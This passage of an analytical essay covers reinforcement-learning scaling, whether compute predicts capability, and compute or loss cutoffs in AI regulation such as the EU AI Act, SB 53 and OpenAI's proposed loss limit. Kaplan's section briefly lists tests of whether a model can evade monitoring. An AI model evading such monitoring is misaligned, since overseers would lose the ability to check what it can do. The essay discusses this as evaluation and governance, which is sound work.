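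Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 hours. The score is 40 per cent after 2,000 hours, 52 per cent after 8,000 and 56 per cent after 16,000. Continuing to 100,000 hours adds less than 4 points. Whether a large run is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from the early part of a curve.

The forecasts worked well. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours predicted the score at 45,000. Repeating a shorter run three times gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other. However, these forecasts extrapolated only by factors of two to three, whereas the Delphi team forecast its largest pre-training run with 300 times less compute.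 The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

Some choices in the recipe changed the ceiling and others mostly changed how fast the model approached it:

| Mostly raised the ceiling | Mostly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| A better formula for turning rewards into updates | How to average the updates over attempts |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | How to rescale the advantages |
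| More problems per training step | Writing new attempts while training continues |
| Letting the model write longer answers | |
| A larger model | |

Numerical precision mattered because one program generates the attempts and another trains the model on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The division between changes that affect the ceiling and those that affect speed isn't always this clear. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their final recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling, even with the older update formula, and differed mainly in speed.

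A training recipe that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. Smaller batches of problems gave higher scores early on but levelled off sooner, while a 32,000-token limit on answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Chip-hours also aren't the same as FLOP. Generating new attempts while the model trains saves time partly because fewer chips sit idle, and that saving wouldn't show up in a FLOP count.

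The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The gain from reinforcement learning thus depends on the starting model, so a single rate for converting reinforcement-learning compute into equivalent pretraining compute is unlikely to hold for every model.

Predictions are less reliable for tasks other than the training task. Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of their forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the type of test. When they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

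Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models had gained new abilities or only become more consistent, by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Most often, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but lowered the score on 1,024 attempts. The base model could already solve those problems occasionally, so pre-training had provided much of the ability. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, the Qwen model's score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on a single attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent on 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore enable a model to solve, in a practical number of attempts, problems that the base model almost never solved.

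### Does reinforcement learning give poor returns?

Returns to compute can be predictable but small. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models very slowly for each FLOP. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent.

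In log-odds, those gains are 2.8 and 1.4, so by this measure it would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning to match a 100-fold increase in compute per answer. In OpenAI's graph for o3, the score rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this pattern.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as compute per answer does for the same gain, it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, which is roughly the gap between GPT generations. Ord thinks part of the reason is that the model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it may make a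 long attempt at a problem and learn only whether the final answer was right.

Ord's figures amount to a rough formula for AIME:

log-odds = constant + 2.1 × log₁₀(P) + 0.7 × log₁₀(R) + 1.4 × log₁₀(I)

P is pre-training compute, R is reinforcement-learning compute and I is compute per answer. The 2.1 is the least certain number because it depends on converting one estimate into another. In Denain's data on MATH Level 5, ten times the training compute came with a gain of 17 percentage points, or about 0.7 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. If that slope applied to AIME, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute would help as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and the millionfold figure would fall to a hundredfold. The two tests and sets of models are different, so this mostly shows how little we can conclude from the data.

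Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point about the other slopes. OpenAI's graphs have only a few data points each, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. Better training recipes also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, models trained with their best recipe improved more than twice as fast as those trained with DeepSeek's method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, for a problem a model can already solve, letting it reason for longer is often cheaper than training it more.

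Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. The following table shows how total training compute changes as reinforcement learning grows in tenfold steps:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total, relative to pre-training | Rise in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
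| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

On Ord's slope, each step down the table adds about 0.7 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 67 per cent. The first two steps together only double total compute. The third multiplies it by 5.5, and by Ord's formula, a developer would gain three times as much by spending that increase on pre-training.

Figures for how much compute developers use on reinforcement learning are hard to find. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ord puts the figure for the first reasoning models at about 1 per cent. A graph that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached about 100 per cent. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute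 would grow from 1 to 100 per cent of pre-training compute in eight months, and such growth would soon become unaffordable after that.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Under the earlier pattern, in which each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the compute of the last, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

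GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its pre-training compute predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and extended it to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend, but it disappointed because smaller models with more post-training had become so good.

Epoch AI illustrates the choice with round numbers. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, so a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods are worth ten times the pre-training compute, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well. OpenAI could then have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 too, but developing them takes many experiments, which are slower and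 more expensive on a large model. Epoch AI thinks competition, particularly from Anthropic's coding models, left OpenAI too little time for this.

This account is plausible but uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, and the tenfold saving is an estimate from limited data that varies between benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI expects that developing GPT-5, including experiments, took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, the comparison also depends on whether one counts that model's compute.

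Loss can also rank finished models in the wrong order. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) relays figures from Anthropic in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

GPT-5 came out half a year after GPT-4.5, so it also benefited from other improvements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better comparison because Anthropic released it in the same month as GPT-4.5. On Anthropic's own index, which may favour Claude a little, it scores 140, slightly above GPT-4.5. Its loss is nearly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which scores 130, so nearly all of the 10-point gain must have come after pre-training. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025), while the hardware estimates for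 GPT-4.5 start at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the top score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but data and other methods also improved over the same period.

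### Did pre-training compute start to matter again?

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because low-compute gains from reinforcement learning would run out and OpenAI would have many more chips. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits big bets on both pre-training and reinforcement learning but gives no FLOP figure. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, referred to more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train the model. GPT-4.5 probably used 40,000 to 100,000 older chips. This fits the forecast, but the number of chips is a poor guide to total compute without the length of the run.

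Pre-training has clearly improved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. More compute could explain the faster decline, but so could better architectures or data.

Anthropic's models suggest that the largest budgets still aren't necessary for a leading model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often considerably less. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but the share is unknown. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the strongest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, some of the 2026 models used less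 compute than the lowest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, so total training compute doesn't correctly rank models from different years either.

### Which compute still predicts?

Pre-training compute still predicts loss and, as GPT-4.5 showed, the scores of models without much reasoning training. For reasoning models, counting reinforcement learning compute in the total improves predictions little while its share is small and changing quickly, because a large gain in ability then comes with only a tiny increase in total FLOP.

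Total training compute could predict capability better once developers settle on a stable split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With Ord's slopes of 2.1 for pre-training and 0.7 for reinforcement learning, a developer gets the highest score for a given training budget by spending a quarter of it on reinforcement learning (0.7 / 2.8). If both slopes are 0.7, the best share is half. In both cases the best share is the same at every budget, so a developer that kept to it would again see log-odds rise in a straight line with total training compute. This assumes that the slopes stay fixed, which is doubtful given Khatri and colleagues' results with different recipes and model sizes.

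Any such forecast has to account separately for compute per answer. On Ord's figures for AIME, the same model could score 20 or 80 per cent depending on how long it reasons, so a prediction of its score is incomplete without a limit on tokens or cost. The compute needed for a given score also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's reply to Ord, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that, across tasks, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

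Together, all three amounts should therefore predict a reasoning model's scores better than pre-training compute alone, at least for one developer over a short period. Nobody has yet shown how much better the predictions would be across developers. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work a scaling law that combines pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data. Fitting one would require figures that the leading companies mostly keep private.

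## How often would a compute cutoff misjudge a model?

A compute cutoff misjudges a model when the model performs like a typical model on the other side of the cutoff. If released models vary in efficiency as much as Mertens and colleagues found, a cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP would misjudge about a third of the models trained with half or twice that much compute, and about 6 per cent of those trained with a tenth or ten times as much. These error rates are tolerable if the cutoff only decides which models to examine, but they are a serious problem if it decides which models to ban.

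### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the cutoff. The count includes compute used for any work meant to make the model more capable before release. A recital lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning fits the same description. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

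California's SB 53 sets its cutoff at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above the cutoff must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same cutoff, and amendments have brought it close to the California law.

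Changing which compute is counted can be enough to move a model across a cutoff. For example, the total for Google's Gemma 3 12B is 4.3 times as large when it includes the compute of the model's teacher.

### How large is the error?

Among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as the 10th. On a logarithmic scale that is a gap of 1.6 orders of magnitude, or 0.8 on either side of the middle:

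log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.6

10^(25 − 0.8) to 10^(25 + 0.8) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

So a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like a typical model trained with any amount of compute in that range, and one model in five would fall outside it.

If efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, the same gap determines the chance of misjudging a model at any distance from the cutoff. The table also shows results for a narrower and a wider gap because the 41-fold figure is uncertain.

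| Model's compute, relative to the cutoff | Chance of error, 10-fold gap | 41-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times more or less | 22% | 32% | 35% |
| 3 times more or less | 11% | 22% | 27% |
| 10 times more or less | 0.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 100 times more or less | almost 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The 41-fold figure is probably too wide. Some of the models, such as those built for programming, look inefficient on MMLU-Pro but aren't weak. Test conditions also differ, because Mertens and colleagues took some scores from the developers' own reports. Changing the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's score on the original MMLU by 3.6 points, and on their slope a gain of that size corresponds to 1.7 times the compute. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models add more scatter. Random variation in the scores adds little, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions.

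The 41-fold gap may also be too small. It is what remains after the regression removes differences between developers and between periods, but a law would apply one compute cutoff to every developer for years. Among major developers, those differences account for about 19 per cent of the variation in scores, on top of the 36 per cent that the regression leaves unexplained. Including them would widen the gap to roughly 100-fold. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which could widen it further.

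It is also unclear whether the figure applies to the models the laws target, because most of the sample consists of open models far smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 41-fold gap comes from converting a spread of 1.27 in log-odds into compute with a slope of 0.79. The same spread would equal a 14-fold gap with the slope of 1.10 that the researchers found for the smaller half of the major developers' models. It would equal a gap of about 500-fold with the slope of 0.47 they found for the larger half, although scores may vary less among large models.

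The range also depends on the ability being tested. On MATH Level 5, the efficiency gap is 186-fold, so the range around 10²⁵ FLOP would run from about 7 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ and include both legal cutoffs.

The two laws' cutoffs are only a factor of ten apart. With a 41-fold gap, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would outperform one trained with 10²⁶ about 13 per cent of the time. Most of the measured gains from architecture are smaller than tenfold, at 1.3 to 2 times for hybrids and from under 2 to about 7 times for mixture-of-experts models. Switching architecture would therefore usually shift a model by less than the distance between the cutoffs.

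### False alarms and misses

A compute cutoff produces a false alarm when a model above it lacks the capability the law assumes, and a miss when a model below it has that capability. Misses are likely to be more common, because developers train many more models below a high cutoff than above it.

Suppose developers release 100 models at a tenth of the cutoff, 30 at a third of it, 10 at three times the cutoff and 5 at ten times. With the 41-fold gap, about 12 of the 130 models below the cutoff perform like typical models above it, and 2 or 3 of the 15 above it perform like typical models below it. The cutoff therefore classifies most models correctly but misses about half of the capable ones.

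Lowering the cutoff to a fifth of its old value would add the 30 models just below the old cutoff. Misses would fall from 12 to about 6, but false alarms would rise to about 26. A law that banned every model above the cutoff would then ban about 26 harmless models. If the law only required tests, developers would test those models unnecessarily, but the results would show that they were harmless. Misses would have no similar check, because nobody would have to examine a model below the cutoff.

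More generally, if p is the chance that a model is above the level of concern, it makes sense to flag the model when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If both errors are equally bad, the cutoff should be the compute at which a typical model reaches the capability level in question, and models near it have about an even chance of being misjudged. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should flag any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance of reaching that level. With a 41-fold gap, that puts the cutoff at about one-eleventh of the compute a typical model would need. A low cutoff can therefore make up for poor accuracy in a first filter. This works less well when the cutoff is used as a verdict, because each false alarm then does far more harm.

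In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training runs above a compute cutoff. The ban works only if models trained below the cutoff aren't dangerous. If one were dangerous, the mistake would be hard to undo, because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. As training gets more efficient, governments would have to lower the cutoff and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, so the proposed agreement also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

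The 10²⁶ FLOP cutoff may already have missed some important models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than that. SB 53's reporting duty for new frontier models wouldn't cover those releases, though Anthropic's duties as a company continue if any of its models exceeds the cutoff. backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods cut the requirement threefold, as Nesov guesses, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. That is exactly the cutoff the two states chose, which for now leaves no margin for further efficiency gains.

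### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is currently the best single measure for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with capability, and so with potential risk. A developer knows it before training starts, it is fairly easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help to check it. It also rises with cost, so a high cutoff spares academics and small companies. They think a model's abilities and how people use it, rather than compute, should determine what safety measures it needs.

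*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why a compute cutoff appealed to regulators. Larger pre-training runs needed more chips and energy, which governments can track, and scaling laws roughly predicted what a run would produce. The paper ties these advantages to the period when pre-training was the main source of progress. Chips are still as easy to track, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make the predictions less reliable.

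In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker calls existing compute cutoffs shortsighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A fixed cutoff also leaves out compute used after training, and it is the same for biology models and chatbots, although a specialist model may need far less compute to be risky. Hooker recommends adjusting the cutoff as the field changes, for instance by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

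Most of this is a convincing objection to using a fixed number alone, and Heim and Koessler agree that regulators should update cutoffs and add other measures. It is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter, because poor forecasts of specific abilities are a reason to test more models, and compute is one of the few things a regulator can use to decide whether to test a model before it exists. Specialist models are a harder problem, because a general cutoff low enough to include them would include almost everything. They probably need a separate rule for models trained on, say, biological data.

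A percentile cutoff always flags the year's largest models, even if none is dangerous, and it stops flagging a dangerous amount of compute once that amount becomes common. Lowering an absolute cutoff as training becomes more efficient would target dangerous models better, but no one knows how fast to lower it, because estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

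### Effective compute and capability tests

The obvious fix is to use effective compute, which accounts for better methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used it internally, making a fourfold increase since the last full round of tests one of the triggers for another round. A developer can estimate the gain from new methods by training small models with both its old and new methods. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's experiments and choice of baseline, and the gain may be different at full scale.

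If a regulator corrected every model for its developer's average efficiency and its release date, the gap would shrink only from about 100-fold to 41-fold. The remaining gap comes from differences between models made by the same company.

Capability tests measure the finished model, so they don't require a forecast. But their results come too late to help decide whether to start a training run, and they mainly give a lower limit on what the model can do, because it may fail a task it is capable of if testers use a bad prompt or allow too little reasoning time. Many companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take precautions once a model reaches a given ability. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, points out that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations and judges that evaluations aren't on track to fill that role.

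Rapid progress makes the problem worse. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk stays below some level, which requires tests the model still fails. One suggestion is to use problems that nobody has solved yet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that tests frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A low compute cutoff followed by imperfect tests is still better than either alone, because the cutoff can be applied before training and the tests can correct its false alarms.

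### A limit on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on perplexity, or pre-training loss. Developers would agree not to train below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The Rupture Brief cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not say which.

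A loss limit counts efficiency gains that a compute cutoff misses, because loss falls when a developer finds better data or a better architecture. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss much better than compute for that reason.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with three objections. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower score on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit set between their two losses would have misjudged both, stopping GPT-4.5 and allowing the stronger o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a given loss roughly indicates a model's minimum capability but gives little information about its maximum.

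OpenAI's chart supports this over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Choosing a loss limit therefore involves much the same guesswork as choosing a FLOP limit.

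Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can raise the measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that could be trained never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating when a company changes its tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

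Differences between tokenizers can also distort an honest comparison. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 975 on a passage. If one tokenizer splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the losses per token are 0.75 and 0.61, and only the second model breaks a limit at 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided the developers test on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset.

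The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A FLOP count that includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does, reduces this pressure, although a small amount of such training can still bring a large gain in capability.

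Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods under the limit. If it were later lifted or broken, companies could use all those methods at once and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be good on balance, because it would slow development for a while and governments or companies could amend it. They would prefer it to come with limits on the research itself and an outside body to judge compliance. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name such a body.

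Kaplan suggests tracking three measures instead of a single loss limit: a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, since outsiders can't test unreleased models. This approach would catch a case like o3, but it has the same weaknesses as capability tests, and none of the three measures is available before a model has been trained.

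In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, including compute for experiments. This limit would not rely on compute to predict what any one model can do. The difficulty would instead be deciding which work counts. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute.
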